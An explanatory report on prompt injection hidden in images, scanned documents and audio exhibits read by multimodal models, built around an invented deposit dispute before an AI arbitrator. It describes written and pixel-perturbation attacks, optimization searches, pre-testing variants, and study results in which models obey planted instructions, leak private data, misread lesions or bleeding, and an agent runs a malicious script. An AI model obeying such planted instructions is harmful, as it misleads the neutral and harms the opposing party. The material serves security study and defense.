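# Instructions embedded in images, scans and audio evidence read by multimodal models

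## How does a model read an exhibit, and where can an instruction enter?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or sound as well as text. Arbitrators, mediators and parties now use language models to summarize case files, analyze claims and draft decisions, and those files come from people with a stake in the result. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model should only read, so that the model acts on them. Hidden text in filings has already led to sanctions in Connecticut and Brazil. An exhibit, meaning a photo, scan, video or recording that a party submits as evidence, can also contain an instruction. Removing it is harder than deleting a line of text, because it occupies the same pixels or seconds of sound as details that may decide the case, such as a stain, handwriting or a tone of voice.

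From here on, the example is an invented dispute over a tenancy deposit. A landlord keeps £600 of the deposit to repaint a stained wall, and the tenant says the stain was there when she moved in. The landlord files a photo of the wall, taken on the day she left, and a scan of the handwritten inventory from the day she arrived, which has a faint pencil note beside the word "walls". The tenant files a voicemail in which the landlord's agent, over traffic noise, seems to tell her not to worry about the wall. A mediator gives all three exhibits to a multimodal model and asks what they show and how to split the money.

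Real deposit disputes are decided on much the same material. *Evidence for deposit disputes*, guidance from the British deposit-protection scheme mydeposits, tells landlords that the adjudicator will not visit the property or interview anyone, which leaves the adjudicator with only the files. It advises them to send signed inventories and date-stamped photos and videos.

### From a photograph to a row of vectors

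Software first decodes the photo into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. It then shrinks the grid, or cuts it into tiles, to fit the size the model accepts. Shrinking matters for the inventory because it can blur away a faint pencil note but leave large writing legible.

The software next divides the grid into small squares called patches. LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model from 2023, splits a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each holding 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. Newer models generally accept larger pictures, and the makers of commercial models publish little about this stage, but the open designs show the principle.

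An image encoder, a neural network that turns patches into vectors (lists of numbers), multiplies the contents of each patch by a learned matrix and adds a vector that stands for the patch's place in the picture:

$$z_i = E x_i + p_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of pixel values in patch $i$, $E$ is the learned matrix and $p_i$ is the position vector. At this stage each vector describes only one small square. The encoder's later layers mix the vectors, adding information to each from the others in proportion to a learned measure of relevance. The vectors can then represent a letter that spans four patches, or a brown patch as part of a stain instead of a shadow.

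A last small network, the projector, converts each of these vectors to the length that the language model uses for its own word vectors. The model then receives a single row:

$$[\,s_1,\dots,s_m,\;v_1,\dots,v_n,\;u_1,\dots,u_k\,]$$

The $s$ vectors come from the mediator's prompt, the $v$ vectors from the photo, and the $u$ vectors from whatever text follows it. The model produces its answer piece by piece from this row of vectors. Some models have no separate encoder and take in the patches more directly, but they also end up with one row.

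The scanned inventory may reach the model differently. Many systems run optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into machine-readable text, and pass only that text to the model. A PDF can also contain both an image of the page and a separate text layer. These need not match, so the model may receive different words from those the mediator sees on the page.

### Two routes for a voicemail

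Sound reaches a model either as a transcript or through an audio encoder. On the transcript route, a speech recognizer converts the speech to text and the software pastes that text into the prompt. The language model receives only the words, without the tone, hesitation or traffic noise in the recording. If the recognizer gets a phrase such as "don't worry about the wall" wrong, the model cannot catch the error. An instruction in the voicemail can reach the model only as words in the transcript, which the mediator can also read.

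An audio encoder turns sound into vectors, as the image encoder does with pictures. Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, takes up to 30 seconds of sound at a time and measures the energy in each pitch band every hundredth of a second. This yields 3,000 columns of numbers, which the encoder condenses into 1,500 vectors. Whisper then turns those vectors into a transcript. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model, reuses the Whisper encoder but passes its output to a language model. In a model like this, the tenant's voicemail enters the row as vectors that keep some of the agent's tone. An instruction can enter the same way without appearing as text that the mediator could check.

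### Why nothing marks the result as evidence

A language model applies the same learned weights to every position in its input. No entry in a vector records who supplied the content or whether that person had authority to give instructions. Developers add special symbols to mark where an image begins and ends, and to separate the operator's standing instructions from a user's message. But these symbols are also input, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. A model may tend to treat the marked parts differently, but its architecture doesn't enforce the distinction.

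A model can usually distinguish vectors that came from a picture from those that came from text, but that does not determine whether it should act on them. People photograph exam questions, forms and error messages and expect the model to act on the writing, so developers cannot simply train models to ignore writing in images. When the model receives a transcript, it cannot even distinguish the origin, because the agent's words arrive as ordinary text, as if the mediator had typed them.

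Software around the model could inspect exhibits before the model reads them, but common filters don't check images. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its account of earlier work, that the usual defenses classify or score the text of a request and leave the pixels of an attached picture unexamined. The paper's own attack had a different goal, to extract private images from a system that looks up pictures in a database. It worked almost as well when the researchers moved the instruction from the text into the submitted image.

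### Text anyone can read, text people overlook, and perturbations

Security researchers distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes into the model's prompt, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in external content that the model processes (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Image-based Prompt Injection*). An injection in an exhibit is indirect when the mediator uploads the file. The label fits less neatly when a party uploads its own exhibit to an online service, since the party is then a user of the system. Little changes in practice, however, because the party still supplies only a file and someone else writes the model's instructions.

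What matters more in a dispute is who could notice. Take the landlord's photo.

- **Conspicuous text.** A note taped to the wall beside the stain tells any AI system to find for the landlord. The mediator, the tenant and the model can all read it.
- **Faint text.** The same sentence stands in pale letters on pale plaster, or very small in a corner. It is still writing, and a person who enlarged the picture or raised the contrast would find it. Most people would not look.
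- **A perturbation.** The photo contains no writing at all. Someone has computed small changes to many pixels that steer the model, and the picture looks like any other photo of a stained wall.

The following sections refer to conspicuous and faint text as written instructions. Writing them takes no technical skill, and OCR may be able to recover them. A perturbation has to be computed, and it contains no text for OCR to recover. In the voicemail, the counterparts of conspicuous text, faint text and a perturbation are a sentence spoken aloud, a murmur under the traffic noise and a computed change to the sound wave. Jica and colleagues credit Bagdasaryan and co-workers with the early demonstration that altered images and audio clips can make a multimodal model follow the instructions encoded in them.

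Researchers measure all of these by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. That rate depends on what counts as a success. Nagaraja and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the model produced the attacker's dictated words instead of a description of the picture. With bright, visible text, their twelve wordings succeeded between 73 and 100 percent of the time. When they made the text hard for people to see, the best configuration reached 64 percent. They tested only GPT-4-turbo, which is several generations old, and they sent the picture without any accompanying text. A mediator's model would also receive the mediator's question, so the exhibit's instruction would not be the only thing it had to respond to.

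A study of disputes must also count successes more strictly, by subtracting the rate at which the model reaches the same finding without the instruction. Suppose a model sides with the landlord in 40 of 100 runs on the clean photo and in 55 of 100 runs on the doctored one. A study that counted every finding for the landlord as a success would report 55 percent, though the instruction accounts for only 15 points of it. An attack that makes the model print a nonsense word doesn't need this correction, because no model prints that word by chance. But no litigant would want that attack, since everyone would notice it. The 15-point shift is more useful to the landlord and harder to detect.

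### Dispute services in late 2026

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration in the United States, runs the most developed service with a model close to the decision. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch on 3 November 2025, for construction disputes between two parties who both opt in. (The ICDR is the AAA's international division.) The service now also covers commercial cases, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page.

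According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), each party uploads its position statement, evidence and legal authority, and the system generates descriptions of this material that the user can edit. The system then summarizes the whole case, and both parties may comment on the summary. After a human arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, the system analyzes the key issues and drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and signs. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 show that the service also includes a chatbot that answers questions about the documents. A planted instruction could therefore affect the descriptions, the summary, the analysis, the draft award and the chatbot's answers.

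Accounts differ on how much the model decides. Resolution Systems Institute's *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* describes an agentic system (one that works through a task with little supervision) that makes determinations for a human to review. The American Arbitration Association denies on its product page that the tool is an autonomous agent or makes decisions on its own. Yet under the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator, which the human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalizes. For prompt injection, the order of work matters more than the wording, because the human comes to the exhibits after the model has described them and works from a draft the model wrote.

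It is unclear whether the AI Arbitrator processes images. Its "documents-only" format rules out live testimony and therefore, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out, cases that depend on a witness's credibility. It does not rule out photographs, which any construction file may contain. But the Association's rules, product page and July release notes do not list accepted file formats or state whether the model receives the image itself or only text extracted from it. The Association's ordinary filing system, WebFile, offers only a hint. The hearing-exhibits space that the American Arbitration Association (2025) describes takes image files and PDFs of up to 75 megabytes, while the American Arbitration Association's *AAA WebFile® Electronic Case Filing (“ECF”) Guidelines FAQ* (2023) gave audio and video as examples of files that WebFile did not accept.

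JAMS, another large American provider, lists more file types for mediations on its upload page, including JPG, PNG and TIFF for pictures and MP3 and MP4 for recordings. The page describes how to send files to a mediator and does not mention an AI that reads them. All three exhibits in the deposit case could be submitted through such a portal. Whether a model then reads them depends on whether the mediator uses a chatbot.

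The deposit case would be unlikely to reach the AI Arbitrator. The Association limits the platform to monetary claims in its two fields and offers no binding arbitration on it in California, and the 2025 rules set a $2,500 filing fee, several times the sum in dispute. People with smaller disputes use general-purpose AI assistants, many of which accept photographs and some of which accept sound. *AI meets inventory reports*, an article in the British trade publication Property Industry Eye, describes tenants who upload the landlord's check-out report and ask whether he may charge them. No neutral is involved in that setting, and an instruction in the landlord's report would act on the assistant advising the tenant.

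### What the party controls, and what it does not

The landlord controls his photo completely until he files it, but he does not control the mediator's prompt and normally cannot see it. He also does not choose how the software resizes the picture or which other exhibits sit beside it in the row. Security researchers call this a black-box attack, one that relies only on sending inputs and observing outputs. A white-box attack needs access to the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it. Companies keep the weights private for most commercial models and publish them for open ones. A technically able party can compute a perturbation on an open model and hope it transfers, meaning that the same file also works on the mediator's model.

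Jica and colleagues describe a similar attacker, who knows only what kind of service he is attacking. They point out that when someone else submits the doctored image, the attacker gets no reply from the system and cannot adjust his next attempt. A party who files once and waits for a decision has the same problem.

If the mediator uses a commercial model that anyone can rent, the landlord can remove much of the uncertainty about whether his photo will work by testing it on that model beforehand, with a prompt like one a mediator might write. Suppose that each variant of the photo independently has a 5 percent chance of working. After fifty variants, the chance that at least one has worked is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 percent. Because one success may be luck, he would rerun the promising variants and file the one that works most often. An average success rate over many images therefore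 understates the danger from a party who can choose among them, although differences between his guessed prompt and the real one reduce that danger.

Dispute services now sell parties a legitimate way to rehearse their cases. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a simulated decision and which the Association says uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator". Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, a note for clients of the law firm Dechert, suggests that parties use it to try out their dispute packages. Parties were already simulating outcomes with AI, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), slides that its technology chief presented that February. An honest party can use the simulator to learn which arguments are weak, but a dishonest one could use it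 to test whether an instruction planted in an exhibit changes the result, provided that the simulator handles exhibits as the real service does.

But the landlord has to file the exhibit, and the tenant can open it at once in the Association's WebFile exhibits space. She would see a note taped to the wall, and might find pale letters if she enlarged the picture. Both parties also read the AI Arbitrator's case summary, and a summary that suddenly praised the landlord's evidence would raise questions. But the parties do not see the key-issues analysis or the draft award. If an instruction affected only those later stages, the tenant would miss it and only the human arbitrator would be in a position to notice. The tenant could study a perturbed photo for an hour and find nothing. To detect the perturbation, she would need a reason to suspect it and the original file, since a screenshot or compressed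 preview may have lost the altered pixel values.

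## Do models obey writing they find in a photograph or scan?

Writing in pictures misled AI systems before those systems could follow instructions. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) studied CLIP, a network that can classify pictures by matching them to descriptions. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture. According to The Decoder, OpenAI considered this weakness specific to CLIP and attributed it to the network's joint training on pictures and text. That kind of training has since become standard, and LLaVA-1.5, the open model from the previous section, uses a CLIP encoder.

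Two years after the note on the apple, which was only a false label, OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and users soon found that it obeyed handwritten instructions in photographs. Within weeks Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, warned of "a whole new set of vectors for prompt injection attacks". *The Beginner's Guide to Visual Prompt Injections*, from the AI security company Lakera, credits him with showing that off-white text on a white background could also work. These individual demonstrations proved the attack possible but did not measure how often it would succeed.

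Both claims and instructions matter in the deposit case. The landlord's photo might carry the caption "damage caused by tenant", which is a claim, or the taped note to AI systems, which is an instruction. Parties routinely caption photographs, and nobody can object to a caption as such, but that practice doesn't justify a note addressed to the mediator's model.

### When the model already has a question to answer

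The early demonstrations and the tests by Nagaraja and colleagues gave the model little else to do. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case in which the user also asks a real question. The researchers, from UC Berkeley and Meta, took 100 images from DocVQA, a public collection of scanned documents paired with questions, and gave the model each scan with its question. The attacker could change only the image, by adding one line of text at the top.

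In one test, the model had access to a software tool, such as one that pays a bill, and standing instructions to use it only if the user's request required it. An attempt succeeded only if the model called the tool the attacker had chosen with exactly the right details, and merely saying it would make the call did not count. In the other test, the standing instructions contained invented personal details about a user, such as health conditions and financial events, and required the model to keep them private. An attempt succeeded if the model's answer contained the detail the attacker wanted.

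Earlier attacks of this kind described the attacker's task in plain language and hoped the model would carry it out in place of the user's. Chen and colleagues dictated how the answer should begin, which the model could do and still answer the user's question. They then automated the search for better wording: one language model rewrote the line, the target model responded, and another model scored the response. The search could use up to 1,600 queries for each image. For the three commercial models the success rates, in percent, were:

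| Model | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, dictated opening, no search | Tool call, after search | Private data, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 47 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 4 | 47 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 32 | 85 | 99 |

On three open models, the rate for tool calls after the search was 85 to 100 percent. With only 100 images, a figure of 47 percent has a margin of error of about ten points.

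The search mattered most for the two models that resisted best. Successful searches took a median of 17 rounds out of a possible 50 for Claude Opus 4.7, 12 for GPT-5.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing with a single fixed wording would therefore make Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 look nearly safe.

These results also correct the estimate for a landlord who tests fifty variants, each with an independent 5 percent chance of working. Testing helps the landlord a great deal, but less than that formula implies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a rate close to 5 percent before any search. If the chances were independent, 1,600 attempts would produce a success on practically every image, but the search failed on more than half of them. For some combinations of picture, question and target, no rewording seems to work, while for others the search succeeds quickly.

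The landlord would also know less than Chen and colleagues, who ran their search against the right model with the right question. When they moved their finished lines to other scans with other questions, success on tool calls fell from 47 to 30 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 85 to 56 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Images prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 worked on GPT-5.5 in 20 percent of cases and on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39 percent. A landlord who could guess neither the question nor the model would have less success for both reasons.

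How the file reaches the model may also matter. In these tests the image was part of the user's message, as it would be if the mediator uploaded it to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues expect, but did not test, that embedded instructions would succeed less often when software fetches the image and passes it to the model as tool output, because developers train models to give such output less weight.

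Mediators often hear from each side in confidence. Suppose the mediator's model has also been told the lowest sum the tenant would accept. The landlord's photo could contain an instruction to include that sum in a summary the landlord will read. Telling the model to keep the sum confidential would be weak protection, judging by the rates of 90 percent and more for private data.

An image can also work together with the text a party files. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on its owner's computer, with standing instructions that warned the model against obeying outside content. Even after a long search, text messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32 percent of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple text message with an optimized image succeeded in 90 percent of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100 percent against Gemini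 3.1 Pro. The researchers then sent one such message and image to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script. Someone who checks the landlord's written statement and his photo separately could therefore miss an attack that depends on both. None of the simple defenses that Chen and colleagues tried brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three commercial models.

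### How visible does the writing have to be?

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed the added line mainly when it was easy to see. In the smallest type, success on tool calls fell from 47 to 5 percent for GPT-5.5 and to 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model ever followed the line when it nearly matched the color of the page. Position also mattered. In the center of the page, the rates were 0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

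Unlike the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instruction 76 percent of the time in the smallest type and 77 percent of the time when it was nearly invisible, compared with 85 percent for the standard version. When the instruction was away from the top of the page, the rate was still between 36 and 63 percent. So a landlord who wrote in pale letters on pale plaster would probably fail with two of these models but might well succeed with the third. The tenant's chance of catching him by looking therefore depends on which model is used, and she may not know which one it is.

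In their tests on GPT-4-turbo, Nagaraja and colleagues looked for large, even surfaces to write on, such as a bare wall. The model followed hidden text most often, 64 percent of the time, when the letters were one uniform color slightly brighter than the surface. With no difference in brightness, the rate dropped to 18 percent. Blending each letter into the background pixel by pixel hid the text best, but the model then followed it at most 10 percent of the time, often because it failed to detect the writing.

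Type size seems to matter only until the model can read the text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, a Cisco study, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful requests into images of black type on white, in twelve sizes. They sent the images to four models with a message to follow the instructions shown, and counted an attack as successful when the model gave harmful help. At the smallest size, success rates ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-4o to 24 percent for the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B. The rates rose steeply over the next few sizes and then leveled off.

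Balakrishnan and colleagues also tilted and blurred the pictures. A tilt of 30 degrees cut the compliance rate by about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral-Large-3 and by somewhat less for Qwen3-VL-4B, while GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Heavy blur cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 18 percent to 0.7 percent, but Mistral-Large-3 still complied with 27 percent of requests. A note taped to a wall and photographed from one side in poor light may therefore work less often than the flat, sharp text that most studies use.

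Cisco researchers also used separate models to convert each picture, and the plain text of the same request, into vectors. The attack succeeded more often when the two vectors were closer, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93 across type sizes. In a Cisco blog post about the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest using this distance to flag risky images with little computation. The drawback for exhibits is that the software needs some known wording to compare the image with, and a genuine inventory is also full of legible text.

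The Cisco figures are little evidence of how a mediator's model would treat writing in an image, because the user in those tests told the model to obey the picture. They measure whether a model can read a harmful request in a picture and whether it then refuses. An instruction to favor the landlord contains nothing that a model has learned to refuse.

### Why typed instructions carry more weight

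When typed text and a picture of text give conflicting instructions, models tend to follow the typed text. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 21 pairs of harmless instructions that no single answer could satisfy, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. Each model received one instruction as typed text and the other as a picture of text, and the order varied. Every model followed the typed instruction more often. The ratio was two to one for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 to one for Kimi-K2.6, an open model. The second ratio is rough because Kimi-K2.6 followed the picture only about once in the 420 queries each model answered.

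When the researchers gave only one instruction, all six models followed it nearly every time, whether it was typed or shown in an image. The models could therefore read and act on instructions in images, and they favored typed ones only when the two conflicted.

*Render Before Reading* traces this preference to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples, and use pictures mainly as things to describe or answer questions about. The paper compares open models before and after this training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the training raised the success rate of typed injections from 2 to 69 percent, but that of pictured injections only from 0 to 5 percent. Further training on harmless instructions in picture form raised the success rate of pictured injections by 13 to 19 percentage points in three models. The gap between typed and pictured injections could therefore narrow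 as developers teach models to operate computers by looking at the screen, even if nobody intends it.

This seems hard to reconcile with a success rate of 47 or 85 percent for a line of text in a scan. But Chen and colleagues also found that a plain instruction in a picture seldom overrides a user's question. The three commercial models complied in 0 to 18 percent of cases. Their own attack avoids this conflict because the model can begin its answer as dictated and then deal with the question, much as if it had a single instruction. They also searched for wording that worked, whereas the 21 pairs were fixed.

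In *Render Before Reading*, the gap between text and pictures also narrows when attackers search for attacks that work, and some models gain almost no protection from receiving the instruction as a picture. The paper pooled attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task, and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of these attacks worked. On a set of banking tasks, converting the attacker's text into pictures cut the success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 98 to 10 percent. The rate fell only from 19 to 17 percent for GPT-5.5, from 14 to 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 100 to 98 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

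Zhang, Baroian and colleagues nonetheless use the gap as a defense, with software that converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. That could help with the landlord's written statement, but not with his photo or the scanned inventory, where any instruction is already in an image. The researchers list scanned PDFs among the cases their method does not protect. Running OCR on the inventory makes the problem worse, because it turns any instruction there into typed text, which models follow more readily.

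A mediator's question to the model may also be easier to exploit with an injection than the question in either study. Unlike a request to read a figure from a form, "How should the deposit be split?" has many right answers, so a model could answer it while also following an injected instruction to give the whole deposit to the landlord.

### Can writing change an assessment?

To win his £600, the landlord needs the model to interpret the wall differently, or at least to report it differently, rather than to make a tool call or leak a secret. The closest tests come from medicine. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) took 18 images of confirmed malignant lesions, including CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They asked four models from 2024 to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to call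 the organ healthy. The instruction appeared as typed text, as writing in the image itself, or as writing in another image shown just before it.

All four models already missed some lesions in the untouched images, so the last column gives the increase:

| Model | Lesions missed, clean image | Lesions missed, with instruction | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 35 |
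| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51 |

Faint text worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, missed 58 percent of lesions with conspicuous text and 33 percent with faint text. Text in the preceding image did less harm overall than text in the image itself. Still, exhibits share one input, so an instruction in the landlord's photo could be written to change how the model reads the tenant's evidence.

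Text in an image may mislead a model without giving it an order. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false on-screen text into videos of operations. One test used ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized the bleeding every time in the unaltered clips and 77 percent of the time when the text denied it. When text announced bleeding in the clips that had none, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90 to 67 percent and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70 to 3 percent. The exact figures are uncertain with so few clips, but all four models tested were less accurate with both kinds of false text.

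The text in these videos was just a false statement, like the word "iPod" on the apple or a caption on the landlord's photo that calls the stain new. A mediator could hardly forbid captions. The model may rely more on the caption when the picture shows little, as with the age of a stain, though nobody seems to have tested that for property damage.

The surgical study also suggests that a mediator who only checked whether a model's conclusion followed from its observations would often miss the attack, because the observations would already be wrong. The researchers asked the models to assess the color, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict, and the attack caused errors in these intermediate steps too. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, for instance, assessed the flow correctly in 73 percent of the untouched clips and in 37 percent of the altered ones. Color assessments were less affected.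 Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that the text on the screen did not match the video.

More recent models make similar mistakes about whether an image is authentic, which parties may well dispute now that anyone can generate a photo of a stained wall. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) put text onto images and asked models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, whether each image was real or fake. Random text caused some errors. Text that named a verdict, or told the model to give one, caused more, even though the instruction had the same length and style as the random text. So the meaning of the words affected the models' answers, beyond any distraction from the text's presence. The attack could make models judge real images to be fake and fake images to be real.

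Models that assign scores seem harder to manipulate with writing alone. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) examined models that rate images on qualities such as safety or how well they match a description. Simple attacks raised the scores only to a limited extent. Text laid over the image worked better than most of these attacks because the judge focused on the words and neglected the rest of the picture, but the effect transferred poorly to judges with more complex reasoning. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested models that review scientific papers and found that altered images raised average scores by 9 to 14 points. The alterations were perturbations computed with full access to three small open models, so the result shows what a technically skilled attacker might achieve, not what a written note would do.

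The medical results are the most worrying for disputes, but they are also the easiest to overstate. Most of the models tested are old, and the text often addressed exactly what the model had to report, whereas a landlord must guess what the mediator will ask. The judge study suggests smaller effects when the model has to weigh several considerations to reach a number, as it would when splitting a deposit. But a landlord with £600 at stake benefits from any shift in his favour, even if the model doesn't misreport every time. Nobody has yet measured that shift by giving a model the same dispute to decide with and without an instruction in an exhibit.

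### Handwriting and the newest models

A handwritten instruction beside "walls" on the scanned inventory would stand out less than a typed line across a photo of a wall, because the inventory already contains pencil notes. There appear to be no published measurements of how often current models follow handwritten instructions. The main examples are still the apple and the notes that GPT-4V obeyed, both of which are demonstrations on old systems. The studies described above that report success rates for writing in images used text added by computer.

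Hard-to-read handwriting may offer some protection, since attacks in the Cisco tests succeeded far less often once the type became too small. That protection is probably shrinking. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that multimodal models already grade scanned handwritten exams, and describes a shift toward grading directly from the scan. A student who writes to the grader in the margin is in much the same position as a landlord who writes to the mediator's model in the inventory, so exam grading would be a natural place to run the missing test.

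There also appear to be no published academic tests of image injection on models released since the beginning of September 2026. The best current evidence on commercial models therefore comes from tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the makers of all three have since announced newer models. Newer models may resist injection better, just as GPT-5.5 ignored faint text that would have misled GPT-4o. But they may also read poor handwriting and pale letters more accurately, which would give attackers more places to put instructions.

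## Can an image carry an instruction that people cannot see?

Yes, an image can carry a hidden instruction if the attacker has the model's weights. Since 2023, researchers have steered open models with photographs that look almost untouched. Commercial models are harder to attack because the attacker has to develop the alteration on another model, and it may not transfer. Transfer almost always failed when the goal was an exact tool call, but it often worked on some commercial models of 2024 and 2025 when the goal was a short fixed answer. A finding that the stain is new is more like a short fixed answer than a tool call.

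### How software finds the change

Suppose the landlord wants the model to answer that the stain is new. Software can search for small changes to his photo that make this answer more likely:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{q\in Q}\log p(y^{*}\mid q,\,x+\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } j$$

Here $x$ is the photo as a list of color values, $\delta$ is the change to each value, and $y^{*}$ is the answer the landlord wants. $Q$ is a set of questions the mediator might ask, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to $y^{*}$. The condition on the right keeps every change within the bound $\varepsilon$.

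Because a model produces its answer piece by piece, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor for each of its $T$ pieces:

$$p(y^{*}\mid q,\,x+\delta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y^{*}_t\mid y^{*}_{<t},\,q,\,x+\delta)$$

Software with access to the model's weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each color value would make the answer more likely. It moves each value slightly in the right direction, reduces any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats.

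Researchers write the bound as a fraction because color values run from 0 to 255. If a pixel of plaster has red at 214, green at 203 and blue at 181, a bound of 8/255 allows red to range from 206 to 222, green from 195 to 211 and blue from 173 to 189. Each value can change by about 3 percent of the full range in either direction, which nobody would notice in one pixel. But a picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 color values, and the software chooses the change to each one separately.

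Random noise of the same strength would have much less effect. The encoder multiplies the 588 values in a patch by learned weights and adds up the results. If the weights are all about the same size, the computed pattern changes this sum about 24 times as much as random noise does. When every value moves eight steps in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by about √588, or 24, times the effect of one value. When the software chooses each direction so that all the effects add up, the sum changes by 588 times that effect.

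Such a pattern is hard to hide on a bare wall, because faint mottling is more visible on even plaster than in a busy street scene. The landlord might have to use a smaller bound on the pixel changes than most studies do.

### From dictated sentences to slanted answers

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues ran this search on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They could make a model reply with a sentence they chose. They could also make it state an instruction in its first reply and then follow it, because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input. A mediator would see that first reply, so the attack was not well hidden. The researchers set no limit on the changes, and they reported example conversations instead of success rates.

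Adding the text to the picture did not work on these two models. Early open models read text poorly, so a computed pattern was the better way to attack them. A written instruction is the easier attack on today's commercial models because they read text very well.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, added limits on how much each pixel could change and measured success on a larger LLaVA model. One attack aimed to make the model answer any request with one exact sentence. It never worked with a limit of 2/255, but it worked on 94 percent of new requests at 4/255 and 99 percent at 8/255. The same image worked across different requests, so the attack would suit a landlord who cannot see the mediator's prompt.

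Their results were much weaker when the model had to adopt a false fact and answer varied questions in line with it. They tried to make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, and tested it on 20 questions that depended on the tower's location. At 8/255, only 5 percent of the answers fit the false fact. The rate rose to 40 percent at 32/255 and 70 percent at 64/255, which lets each color value change by up to about a quarter of its range.

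*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that would matter more to a litigant. The model still answers the user's question from what the picture shows, but the altered picture slants the answer. In one example, a user asks about a chart of a share price, and the model describes the chart in favorable or unfavorable terms, depending on the perturbation. A mediator who read such an answer about the wall would find a relevant, coherent description of it. The researchers used ChatGPT to check the answers, and it rated about 96 percent of them relevant to the question and the picture.

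To make each picture, Zhang and colleagues collected questions about it, had ChatGPT write answers with the desired slant, and searched for a perturbation that made the target model give those answers. The search took between one and three and a half hours per picture on one or two graphics cards. With the perturbation bounded at 32/255, the share of positive answers from the open model MiniGPT-4 rose from 18 to 44 percent, and the share of negative answers rose from 16 to 33 percent. Even with full access to the weights, the method did not always work. The share of negative answers rose only from 3 to 5 percent for LLaVA and fell from 26 to 18 percent for a third model, InstructBLIP.

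### Does the file work on someone else's model?

An attack on a commercial model depends on transfer, meaning that a picture computed against one model also works on another. Bailey and colleagues found that pictures that forced the exact sentence on LLaVA never did so on BLIP-2, another open model, and that pictures made for BLIP-2 never did so on LLaVA. They then computed one picture against two models at once. It worked on those two in 99.8 and 81 percent of cases, but never on a third model.

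A slant transferred better than a sentence. Zhang and colleagues built pictures on MiniGPT-4 and gave them to other models. The table shows the percentage of answers with the intended tone, first for the clean picture and then for the altered one:

| Model that received the picture | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 11 → 31 | 26 → 42 | 63 → 88 |
| LLaVA | 13 → 47 | 3 → 12 | 84 → 59 |
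| GPT-4o | 28 → 23 | 5 → 6 | 67 → 83 |

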